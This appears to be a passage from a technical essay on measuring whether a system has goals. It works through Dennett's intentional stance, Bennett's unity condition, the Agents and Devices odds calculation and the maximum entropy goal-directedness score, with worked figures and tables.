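Larger patterns soon appear. A glider is a group of five cells that reproduces its shape a little further along the diagonal, so it appears to move across the grid. An eater is a group that can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. People who know these patterns can predict a good deal without checking each cell, but only if nothing gets in the way, because stray debris can break either pattern. In principle, one can use such patterns to build a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, including one that plays chess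 against itself.

Someone who watches this machine without knowing what it is sees only a vast array of flickering cells. If they guess that it is playing chess, they can translate certain streams of gliders into chess moves and predict the next one by asking what a good player would do. Dennett calls the saving in computation "stupendous", because the alternative is to calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. That is about a billion billion cell updates for a single move, which would take more than a week at a trillion updates a second.

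The goal doesn't shorten the law, which is already about as short as a law can be. What it saves, apart from calculation, is knowledge of the starting arrangement. Listing the state of every cell takes trillions of bits, while a chess position takes about 250. (The predictor also needs the key that translates gliders into moves, and needs to know how to play chess, but these serve for every game.)

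In exchange, the predictor gives up detail and accepts some errors. The prediction "Rook takes queen" leaves out nearly everything about which cells are on. It may also be wrong, either because the program plays badly or because debris drifts in and breaks the machine.

But most of the saving over a billion billion updates comes from describing the machine at a higher level, not from attributing a goal to it. Dennett mentions the program as an intermediate step between the cells and the desire for checkmate. Suppose someone works out the program and runs it on an ordinary computer, where it takes a billion steps to choose a move. That is a billionth of the work of updating the cells. Running the program also predicts the exact move, unless debris interferes, and requires no assumption about what the machine wants. Predicting from the goal instead can save only part of the remaining billion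 steps, and the prediction is sometimes wrong.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the dependence on computing power precise. Among the models an observer has enough computing power to run, they take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data and measure how much information that model contains. In the Game of Life, an observer with unlimited time needs only the rule. An observer with limited time has to learn the kinds of moving object, their speeds and what happens when they collide. This knowledge takes more bits to write down than the rule but is much quicker to use.

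Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on Rule 54, a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life, by training neural networks to predict its state many steps ahead. Some networks worked through the intermediate states, and others predicted the final one directly. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and as their computing power grew they learned more structure, presumably rules of thumb about moving shapes. Beyond a certain threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, with a much shorter description. The researchers think these networks had probably learned the rule itself.

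Nothing in Rule 54 has a goal, so the experiment supports high-level descriptions in general. It also shows that a description can be longer than its rival and still be better for a predictor with little time. Shorter description and faster computation are therefore different kinds of leverage. Attributing a goal to the chess player makes prediction faster but less accurate, and it has no leverage as a full description of the grid.

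### Behaviours that no single mechanism unites

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by its goals when chemistry goes deeper and can be more precise. One answer is that chemistry can't explain some movements, but he says nobody believes this any more. Two other answers are that we often don't know the chemistry, and that we need no justification for looking at an animal however we like. Bennett finds both in Dennett's writing and thinks the second is what lets thermostats count as having goals.

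Bennett prefers an answer that doesn't depend on ignorance. An animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. We may be able to explain each episode chemically, and that explanation may be better than one that mentions food. But no single chemical explanation covers all these episodes and no others. The episodes are alike in that the animal does something likely to get it food. Under what Bennett calls the unity condition, we may attribute a goal only where it unites behaviours that otherwise have nothing relevant in common.

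He illustrates a failure with a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of a certain chemical. The movement may well feed the animal, but we can explain it without mentioning food, because one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement. To justify attributing the goal of getting food, we need a range of situations that we can describe together only as ones where the animal could get food, and a range of movements that we can describe together only as ways of getting it. To allow for mistakes, Bennett requires only that the situation resemble, as far as the animal can perceive, one in which the movement would have worked.

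The ordinary thermostat fails for the same reason as the sea creature. A single mechanism links one reading to one switch. Bennett still allows it the bare skeleton of a goal, since it does what will warm the room when the room is cold. He denies even this to a vending machine, because it does nothing to get coins.

Dennett describes how to improve a thermostat. We could give it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. We could also let it buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. The description "it is trying to keep the room warm" covers all of this behaviour, but no single link between a reading and a switch does so. Dennett insists that there is no magic moment at which such a device acquires real beliefs.

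Dennett (1993), replying to Bennett in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, doubts that the unity condition draws a line either. Where one theorist sees a unifying concept, another may see shorthand for "a mere disjunction of tropisms", a list of automatic responses. On this view, the food-seeking animal differs from the sea creature only in having more triggers.

We can partly settle the dispute by comparing the lengths of the two descriptions. Suppose it takes 40 bits to state each trigger, and 400 bits to state the goal of getting food together with a way to work out what will achieve it. Listing the triggers takes only 120 bits for an animal with three, but 2,000 bits for an animal with fifty, so the goal is the shorter description only of the second animal. Dennett is right that the difference is one of degree. Bennett accepts this, but adds that some things "fall right off the bottom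 end of the scale". The thermostat, which has only one trigger, is one of them.

But the list and the goal also differ in what they let us predict. Suppose we have seen an animal run, swim, climb and kill for food, and now it smells food underground. The list of past triggers doesn't include this one, so we can't use it to predict what the animal will do, but we can predict from the goal that it will dig. Bennett asks what entitles us to trust this prediction and suggests two answers, both of which Dennett accepts. Evolution may have kept many separate mechanisms because each helped to feed the animal's ancestors, or the animal may have learned from experience what gets it food.

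The unity condition is a better reply to Nozick than the stockbroker example because it works even if the Martians can explain every episode. They would still lack a single account of all the episodes. They could get one by talking about food, but they would then be grouping behaviour by the result it tends to produce, which is most of what we do when we attribute a goal.

McGregor and Chrisley show how a scientist with no concept of goals could arrive at this point. In their thought experiment, a ball rolls down a rugged surface and drops from one of two chutes. In more than nine trials out of ten, a small blob on the floor ends up under the correct chute within five seconds. The angle and speed of the ball's release determine the chute, so the scientist could predict the blob's position from those alone. But the releases that lead to the left chute form a list with no visible pattern. The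 scientist can predict much more simply by noting that the blob ends up where the ball comes out, then working backwards to where it must be after three seconds.

McGregor and Chrisley conclude that a goal-like description is convenient when the final conditions are easier to describe than the initial ones. If every ball released to the left came out on the left, the scientist wouldn't need to mention where it ended up. A thermostat's reading is as easy to describe as the warm room it leads to, so mentioning a goal isn't more convenient. Mrs Gardner's caller will get home in almost any traffic, and nobody could list all the traffic conditions, so it's easier to describe where he's going.

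### Three ways to choose the rival

Physics gives the most complete description without goals, but it is a poor baseline for testing whether goals add predictive leverage. If the observer has unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the starting state, goals add nothing, so nothing counts as an agent. If we take the amount of computation into account, the test becomes far too easy to pass. Even attributing a desire to a lectern gives predictive leverage, because assuming that it wants to stay put takes vastly less computation than tracking its atoms.

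| System | Goal's leverage over full physics, computation free | Goal's leverage over full physics, computation counted | Goal's leverage over the best known account without goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lectern | None | Very large | None |
| Thermostat | None | Very large | None |
| Chess computer | None | Very large | Saves computation, with some errors |
| Person | None | Very large | Large |

Comparing the goal with full physics gives the same result for all four, whichever way we count. To separate them, we have to compare the goal with the best account that doesn't use goals, at any level of detail. This is often the design-level account. Bennett's condition amounts to this comparison, which is a much harder test to pass.

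Dennett says that the design stance relies on the notion of function, which already involves purpose. If the rival description of a thermostat is "it is for keeping the room at 20 degrees", we are comparing a goal with itself. The rival description has to cover what the switch does at each reading and leave out what the switch is for. Orseau and colleagues prove that any agent description can be rewritten as a device description, so even then the two can perform almost equally well.

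*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test that doesn't require comparing the goal-based description with a rival. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. Given such a problem and a physical system, one can in principle check whether the system's internal states behave like beliefs about the hidden facts and whether it acts optimally on those beliefs. But McGregor, timorl and Virgo found a rational interpretation for every policy, which suggests that consistency alone is a weak requirement if we can choose the problem to suit the system. We would still need a reason to reject contrived problems, which the comparison with a rival description was supposed to supply.

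The remaining option is to specify what the observer can see and store, how long they may calculate and how accurate the prediction must be, then compare the account that uses a goal with the least demanding account without goals that meets those terms. If we didn't look for the least demanding one, a rock on a rugged slope would seem to have a goal whenever the observer couldn't simulate its bounces. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could serve as a principle for choosing an observer's frame of reference, but they leave open how to defend it against other principles. Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about objective measurement also apply here, because somebody has to set the terms.

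We can reduce the arbitrariness by varying the terms of the comparison and seeing when the verdict changes. A thermostat's goal stops being useful once the observer learns one rule. A chess computer's goal stops helping to predict its exact moves when the observer has the program and time to run it. A person's goals remain useful to any observer we know how to build. The Martians could agree with all of this, even though none of these goals would help them. An opponent at the board and an engineer with the source code will still get different amounts of leverage from attributing a goal to the same chess computer, but each can check the other's figure.

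## Computing the odds that a system is an agent

If two descriptions of a system each assign a probability to everything it might do, we can calculate which one fits its behaviour better, and by how much. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg do this in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it optimises.

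The words "agent" and "device" apply to the description of a system rather than to its machinery. One of the paper's examples is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play at a high level without searching ahead. The network only reacts to the board, but describing it as a device would mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go can be stated in one line.

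### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

The observer sees a sequence of inputs and outputs without knowing which device or agent produced it. They therefore combine all the candidate devices into a mixture, which is a weighted average of the probabilities that the devices give to what the system did:

M_d = Σ w_d × P(actions | observations, device d)

The observer fixes the weights w_d beforehand, and they add up to 1. A mixture is never much worse than its best member. If that member has a weight of 1/4, for example, the mixture gives the actions at least a quarter of the probability that the member gives them.

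Each candidate agent has a utility function u, and the observer works out which actions would serve it best in each situation. A perfectly rational agent would always choose one of these, but Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes. With probability 1 − ε, the agent picks one of the best actions, at random if several tie. With probability ε, it picks one of the others. The observer doesn't know ε, so they average over all values from 0 to 1. (*Measuring Goal-Directedness* derives its model of behaviour from the principle of maximum entropy instead.) The agents then form a second mixture:

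M_g = Σ w_u × P(actions | observations, nearly optimal agent with utility function u)

Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives the two mixtures equal odds. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which leaves

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The researchers call the result a subjective probability, because it depends on which devices, goals and weights the observer started with.

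### Five paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter could make the triangle follow any path.

A device in this grid detects only what is in the next cell (a wall, a balloon of one of the four colours, or nothing) and remembers its last move. That makes 24 situations, and each device has a table that assigns a move to each one. There are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, such tables. The researchers also let devices deviate from their tables at random. The mixture starts by giving each move a probability of 1/4, then adjusts these probabilities after each move the system makes. If the system has made the same move on all n earlier visits to a situation, the mixture gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4) on the next visit.

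An agent in the grid has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons. It gets a reward of 1 at that balloon and 0 everywhere else, and later rewards count for less, so its best moves are those on a shortest route to the balloon.

For each path, the researchers report the negative log-likelihood of both mixtures, −ln M_d and −ln M_g. This is the length of each mixture's description of the path, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). Lower is better, and the goal's predictive leverage over these devices is how much lower the agent's figure is. The odds in the last column are calculated from these two figures.

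| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Poor route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Random motion | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

To get the odds for the straight route, we subtract 11.31 from 18.16, which leaves 6.85. The path is therefore e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. The posterior probability of an agent is 944/945, or 99.9%.

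The 11.31 nats come from three sources. Naming one of four balloons takes ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Not knowing the error rate in advance adds ln(T + 1) for a flawless route of T steps, and each choice between two equally good moves adds 0.69. A nineteen-step route with ten such choices would take 11.31 nats in all, compared with 26.3 for guessing every move.

The triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, yet this poor route gives stronger evidence of a goal than the straight one. The researchers explain that this balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted moves. A clumsy agent can therefore still look like an agent if we watch it for long enough and few simple rules would have taken it to the same place.

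In the circles, the triangle made 25 moves. Guessing them at random would take 34.7 nats, and the agent description takes 37.48, so it does worse than random guessing. The device mixture does much better because it has only a few rules to learn. A loop that uses four rules six or seven times each takes about 18 nats.

For the wall-following path, the paper also prints a posterior that doesn't match its likelihoods. It gives the negative log of the agent's probability as 17.24, but the likelihoods imply 25.46. The odds in the table are based on the likelihoods, though either figure makes the device far more probable than the agent.

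However, the explanation without intentions has only been shown to do better than explanations in which the triangle wants a balloon. The researchers mention that we might be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but this goal was not among the four. They reply that a simple rule for turning at walls describes the path without any intention. That is plausible, since many routes avoid walls equally well and we couldn't predict the path from the goal alone. But the figure of 45.55 doesn't show this, because it was calculated for the balloon goals.

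The random path shows another limit of the formula. Describing it by pure guessing among the four moves takes ln 4 nats a step, or 138.6 nats for 100 steps. The device and agent descriptions are both longer than that, so neither compresses the path. The formula still gives a device a 92% probability because it divides all the probability between the two mixtures. If we add pure guessing as a third hypothesis with the same prior odds, it gets about 95%, devices get 5% and agents get less than half a percent. A high posterior for one side may mean only that the other fits even worse, so we also need to check the likelihoods.

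The goal would still predict the straight route better than the device mixture if the devices could use their location. This matters because a sceptic might call the comparison unfair, since the agents' best moves depend on the whole map while a device senses only one cell ahead. Suppose each device instead has a table with a move for every cell in the grid. A shortest route never enters the same cell twice, so the mixture could never use what it had learned about a cell and would predict no better than guessing.

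### A goal that changes halfway

In a sixth path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Describing this path with a model of an agent that has a single fixed goal takes 92.14 nats, while the device mixture takes 64.49, so the odds are about a trillion to one in favor of a device. If we allow the agent to change its goal, the description takes 30.30 nats, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one in favor of an agent.

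The idea comes from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), which models how people work out one another's goals. It gives the example of a woman walking down the street who suddenly stops and runs the other way. An observer may conclude that she has changed her mind about where she is going.

Allowing an agent to change goals can reverse such lopsided odds, so changes need a penalty. Without one, we could explain any path by saying that the triangle wanted to go up, then left, then up again. Orseau and colleagues penalize changes by making them improbable. At step t, the agent changes its goal with probability 1/(t + 1) and otherwise keeps the one it has. The expected number of changes is about four in the first hundred steps and only about two in the next nine hundred.

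The technique comes from data compression. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) proves that describing n steps with m switches among N models takes at most (m + 1)(log₂ N + log₂ n) bits more than the chosen models themselves need. For 100 steps and four goals, this comes to at most 8.6 bits for each stretch with a single goal. Guessing takes 2 bits a step, so a goal that predicts every move exactly gives a shorter description than guessing after five steps. But spelling out a new goal at every step would take about 680 bits, while guessing the whole path takes only 200.

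Allowing goal switches lets a model fit any behaviour only if each switch carries a smaller penalty than the move it explains. Baker and colleagues treat a simple heuristic based on how something is moving as a limiting case of their changing-goal model. If an agent can adopt a new goal at every moment without penalty, its "goal" is just the direction it is moving in, and we are describing a device rather than an agent.

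The comparison still somewhat favored agents, because the researchers didn't allow devices to switch from one table to another. They also used the switching model only for this path, although they say it makes little difference on the others. An observer who split the agents' prior weight equally between fixed and changing goals would reduce the agent's 34-nat lead by at most 0.69 nats.

### Why a goal's lead has a limit

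The devices in the grid are too simple to work out a route, but Orseau and colleagues also consider including every device that a computer program can describe. They use the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight.

Some of these programs can plan. One of them is an interpreter, which reads a utility function, calculates the best action and performs it. If the interpreter takes c bits and the utility function ℓ bits, the two together are a device of c + ℓ bits that does whatever the agent would do. Every agent thus has a twin among the devices with 2^(−c) times its weight, and adding up all the twins gives

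M_d ≥ 2^(−c) × M_g

However long we watch the system, the agent mixture can never lead by more than c bits.

This limit depends on the programming language rather than on the system, because c is the length of a planner, which the agent descriptions did not have to include. A limit of 10,000 bits would hardly matter, since a lead that large would convince anyone. But in a language with a built-in planning command, c might be only a few bits, and then no behaviour could count strongly in favour of an agent.

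There is a similar limit on how far the hypothesis that the system is a device can lead the hypothesis that it is an agent, because a utility function that rewards the system for doing exactly what a device would do can be only slightly longer than the device's own program. Since each hypothesis can lead the other by only a limited amount, further observation eventually stops changing the odds by much.

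To fix this, the researchers penalize computing time as well as length. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) defines a prior that divides a program's weight by the number of steps it takes to run, so each doubling of the running time adds a one-bit penalty. The interpreter's planning time now lowers its weight, and the agent's possible lead rises from c bits to c + log₂ t bits, where t is the interpreter's running time.

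Orseau and colleagues expect this to weaken the limit greatly, but the effect depends on how much computation planning takes. If the interpreter needs a billion steps for each move, the penalty is 35 bits after 40 moves and only 50 bits after a million. The limit rises substantially only if planning is extremely slow. For example, if the running time doubles with every extra move, the limit rises by one bit a move. The prior is also impractical, because the only method Filan and colleagues give for computing it takes doubly exponential time.

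Adding a penalty for running time to device descriptions creates a new problem, because agent descriptions still carry no penalty for planning time. Suppose a device's program is 1,000 bits long and runs for a quadrillion steps, which adds a 50-bit penalty. The utility function "do what this device would do" might take 1,020 bits. The agent description's total is then 30 bits lower, although its goal is contrived and adds nothing to our understanding of the device.

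To prevent this, the researchers suggest a prior of 2^(−2ℓ) for utility functions, which counts a goal's length ℓ twice. The contrived goal now takes 2,040 bits, so the device description is favored at 1,050. A simple goal can still favor the agent description. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits and its running time adds 50, a system with a 400-bit goal takes 800 bits to describe as an agent and 10,450 as a device.

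But doubling the length of goals also penalizes genuine goals that are complicated. A goal of 20,000 bits counts as 40,000 bits in the agent description and only 30,050 in the device description, even though the device is just the same goal with a planner attached. Under these assumptions, any goal longer than 10,050 bits scores worse as an agent than as the equivalent device. If the multiplier were 1.1 instead of 2, the limit would be 100,500 bits, and the contrived goal in the example would still score worse as an agent. The researchers offer the factor of two only as an example, without deriving it, so the method has no principled way to decide how complicated a goal may be.

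### Unlisted goals and false beliefs

Orseau and colleagues present devices as the formal counterpart of Dennett's physical stance and say that they ignore the design stance. But a table of what to do at a wall describes how the triangle works as an engineer would, without any physics, so it is closer to the design stance. Changing the label answers this objection and leaves the method intact, since an account with goals still has to beat the best account without them at any level.

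The choice of goals is a more serious problem. In theory, the agent mixture can include every utility function, but in the experiments it included only four, which the researchers picked by hand for a grid they had designed around those four. Someone studying an unfamiliar animal or program doesn't have such a list of candidate goals.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) replace the list with random sampling. They generate many reward functions at random, find a good policy for each, and generate other policies without using a reward function. They then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of coming from the first group, the policy's goal-directedness is p/(1 − p), the same kind of odds that Orseau and colleagues calculate. To favour simple goals, they also sample reward functions that are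 close to zero almost everywhere.

In 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions each, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state for good. Policies with a reward to pursue did this less often. But the classifier may have learned to detect this clue instead of goal-directedness. In a simulated taxi, Xu and Rivera scrambled 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that it got stuck in loops, and their classifiers rated it about as goal-directed as before. The classifiers make hand-picked goals unnecessary, but they don't yet reliably detect goal-directedness.

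A full list of goals would also contain trivial ones, such as a reward that is the same whatever happens. Every action is optimal for an agent with that reward, and the method splits the probability equally between tied actions. This goal therefore predicts behaviour no better than random guessing, and it compresses nothing. Rewards that are constant except in one place, like those of the four balloon goals, needn't be trivial.

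Constant rewards do cause a problem when the model allows for noise. An indifferent agent can't make a wrong move, so its description shouldn't need extra nats for an unknown error rate. If we add indifference to the list as a fifth goal, describing the random path takes 138.6 nats plus 1.6 to name the goal, or 140.2 in all. That is less than the device's 141.64, so the formula would favour an agent with no preferences by about four to one. Treating pure guessing as a separate hypothesis outside both mixtures solves this.

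Beliefs are the largest omission. Dennett's strategy allows for false beliefs, but the agents in the grid know the whole map and err only by occasionally picking a wrong move at random. An average chess player's mistakes follow a pattern. The player overlooks a distant threat far more often than they give away the queen for nothing, and someone who knows this can predict their moves better.

The general framework allows for false beliefs, because an agent can be uncertain about its environment and learn about it by Bayes' rule. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) shows how to infer such beliefs from behaviour. In one scenario, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look round the corner of a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch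 this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck was probably round the corner. The paper's model reaches the same conclusion by inferring beliefs and desires together. A version in which the student always knows where the trucks are can't explain these judgements. The model also makes serious mistakes less likely than minor ones, which improves on treating errors as random.

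But an observer who can attribute any beliefs to a system can again make every deterministic policy look perfectly rational. McGregor and colleagues, one of whom also worked on *Agents and Devices*, call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and regard it as a challenge for the Bayesian approach. The observer's choice of beliefs must therefore also be penalized or strictly limited. In the food-truck model, the student can be wrong only about which truck is parked where, and he changes his mind only when he sees something new.

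## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Orseau and colleagues weigh a list of goals against a list of devices, while MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt score one goal at a time in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random. They give it in nats, the unit of the path descriptions in the previous section.

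### From a goal to a prediction

Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with a piece of cheese to its left or its right with equal probability. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on and moves left or right, so it either gets the cheese or doesn't. The researchers represent this as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. Arrows run from the cheese's position to the mouse's move, and from both of these to the outcome.

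To score a goal, we first need to know what behaviour it predicts. We can infer from "the mouse wants the cheese" that the mouse will always move towards the cheese only if we assume it never makes mistakes. To avoid that assumption, the researchers consider every average level of success that a policy could reach. For each level, they find the most random policy that reaches it, measuring randomness by entropy, which here means the average uncertainty about each action given what the system observes. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does at the goal.

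For a single decision, each of these policies gives an action a probability proportional to exp(β × u), where u is the action's expected utility and β is called the rationality parameter. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. Suppose a mouse can choose cheese (utility 1), an empty square (0) or a trap (−1), and β is ln 2. Each drop of 1 in utility then halves the probability, so the mouse picks the cheese 4/7 of the time, the empty square 2/7 and the trap 1/7. The agents in *Agents and Devices*, by contrast, would pick the empty square and the trap equally often.

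The MEG of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max over π\* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π\*(D | observations) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

The sum is over all the system's decisions D, and |D| is the number of options at each. The first logarithm is of the probability that a goal-based policy π\* gives to the action the system takes, and the second is of the probability that random guessing gives to it. E_π averages the difference over the situations the system gets into and the actions it takes there. We then choose the π\* that predicts best. This policy always does as well at the goal, on average, as the system does.

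Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it −1. The best π\* also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, with β = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, the goal predicts every move with certainty, so the average log probability is 0 and the MEG is 0.69 nats.

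0.19 nats is 0.28 bits, the same amount that Dennett's bars would save per dot in a frame with 20% noise. This is small for a single trial, but it adds up. After 24 trials, the evidence typically favours the goal over random guessing by about 100 to 1.

### Doubling, reversing and removing the utilities

The units of a utility function are arbitrary, so a mouse that gets 2 for cheese and −2 for missing it has the same preferences as before. But if we fixed β at 1, doubling the utilities would change the score. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, the average log probability would rise from −0.13 to −0.018. For the mouse that gets it 80% of the time, it would fall from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing. MEG avoids this because β can vary. Doubling the utilities halves the best β, so the predictions stay the same.

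Multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change the score either, since β can be negative. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time therefore also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it. The researchers explain that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system performed as it did by accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely by accident as consistent success. They mention that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random. That would make sense for anyone who wants to know which goal a system has, because a mouse that avoids cheese doesn't want it.

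A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. If nothing the mouse does makes cheese more or less likely, every policy has the same average success, and the most random policy with that success chooses every action with equal probability. The goal then predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than guessing. For the same reason, a utility function that gives every outcome the same value scores zero, so MEG doesn't need the special treatment of indifferent agents that the odds calculation needed.

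The highest possible score is the sum of ln |D| over all decisions, and a system reaches it when it always takes the only best action. Long tasks with many options therefore allow higher scores than short tasks with few. A mediocre chess player could outscore a mouse that always takes the best action, because chess involves more choices, so we should compare scores only within the same task.

### Random guessing is an easy rival

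MEG subtracts the score of random guessing, which is the weakest possible rival description, much like the bit map for Dennett's dots. Against such a weak rival, even Dennett's lectern can get the maximum score. Suppose we model the lectern as able to stay, slide left or slide right at each moment, and test the goal of staying where it is. It always takes the only best option, so it scores the maximum of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, every time. If we say instead that it has only one option, the maximum is ln 1, or zero, but then our choice of options has decided whether the lectern counts as having a goal.

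A thermostat that always switches the boiler on or off correctly scores 0.69 nats per decision for the goal of keeping the room at the right temperature, the same as the perfect mouse. The equal scores make sense because the mouse in the example isn't much more sophisticated than the thermostat. The rule "move to the side where the cheese is" predicts its moves just as well as a desire for cheese does. By Bennett's unity condition, the mouse is therefore no better a candidate for having a goal than his sea creature.

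We can fix this by replacing the second term in the formula with the log probability that the best account without goals gives to the system's actions. The score is then the goal's predictive leverage in nats, and it is zero for the lectern, the thermostat and the mouse. But we then have to find that account, a difficulty we avoid when we compare with random guessing.

### An agent beside a cliff

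The researchers tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between the two corners. Wind pushes the agent up an extra square three times in ten. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

They calculated two scores for each policy, one for the true reward and one for a learned utility function. To learn the function, they trained a small neural network to assign a utility to each square, adjusting the network and β to make the predictions as accurate as they could.

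In one experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy but sometimes acted at random. In the other, it always followed an optimal policy, but the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three or four squares along the top row and the last column.

| Policy | MEG for the true reward | MEG with the utility function left open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
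| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random | 0.008 | 0.09 |

As the policy becomes more random, both scores fall almost to zero. Even with the utility function left open, the network doesn't find a goal in behaviour that is nearly all noise. A harder test would use an agent that always makes the same move in a given square, but whose moves the researchers picked at random. Its behaviour would be perfectly orderly without aiming at anything. Neither experiment included such an agent.

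The score in the first column drops surprisingly fast, from 37.8 to 2.4 when only a tenth of the actions are random. If the agent has four possible moves and one of them is always best, a model given the true reward and the 10% rate of random moves would keep about three quarters of the 37.8 nats, or 28. Most of the drop probably occurs because MEG's model assigns low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while this agent is as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless detour. When the utility function is left open, the network can partly compensate by assigning the squares different utilities, and its score of 26.1 is almost eleven times the score for the reward the agent is actually pursuing.

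The problem is different in the easier tasks, where an optimal agent scores only about half as much for the true reward when there are several goal squares as when there is one, though slightly more with four than with three. With more goal squares, more actions tie for best, and MEG's model of a rational agent chooses among them at random. The real agent consistently heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better, and the second column stays high.

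The effect also appears in the mouse example when there is cheese on both sides and the mouse always goes left. The goal of getting cheese scores zero, because either move achieves it, while the goal of getting the left-hand piece scores 0.69. The mouse may well prefer that piece, but it may also like both equally and turn left out of habit. MEG gives the narrower goal the higher score in either case.

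When the utility function is left open, the search therefore tends to shrink the target to fit what the system happened to do, as people do when they gerrymander a target. The researchers argue that because fewer policies do well at the narrower goal, doing well at it is stronger evidence of optimization. This is a reasonable argument that the agent is optimizing something, but the narrower goal is still not the one it was given. Penalizing complicated goals wouldn't help here, because a target of one or two squares is no harder to describe than a target of four. To tell the two goals apart, we would have to block the nearest squares and see whether the agent goes to the others.

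In the first row, the network's average score is 34.3, while the true reward scores 37.8. If the network can represent the true reward, its best utility function must score at least as high as that reward. The search can get stuck on a utility function that is only better than its neighbours, so it gives a lower bound on the best possible score. A low score with an open utility function may therefore mean that the system has no goal, or that the search missed it.

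### Scoring outcomes instead of actions

If a utility function can reward any action in any situation, we can make it reward exactly what the system does. Every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, which brings back the objection that everything has a goal. MEG avoids this by letting the observer choose which variables the utility function may depend on, and so exclude the system's own actions. In CliffWorld, for example, the network could reward being in a particular square but could not reward moving left.

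This works only to the extent that outcomes don't reveal which actions were taken. Even if we can't reward the lectern for choosing to stay, we can get the same effect by rewarding it for being where it is. Wind helps a little in CliffWorld, because the agent's next square doesn't always show which way it tried to move.

Leaving actions out also means MEG can't be used on a system when we can see only its actions. The researchers say that calculating a language model's MEG for the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. We would need to look at how the text affects something else, such as the person reading it.

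The observer can also miss a goal by leaving out a variable that the goal depends on. Suppose a dog fetches whichever of two toys its owner names, and the owner names each equally often. If the utility function depends only on which toy the dog brings back, the dog scores zero, because it brings each toy half the time. If the function also depends on the owner's command, the dog scores 0.69, so the paper recommends including the instruction when scoring a system that follows instructions. But a utility function that depends on more variables can fit more behaviour after the fact, so observers can't solve the problem by adding variables indiscriminately. The researchers therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

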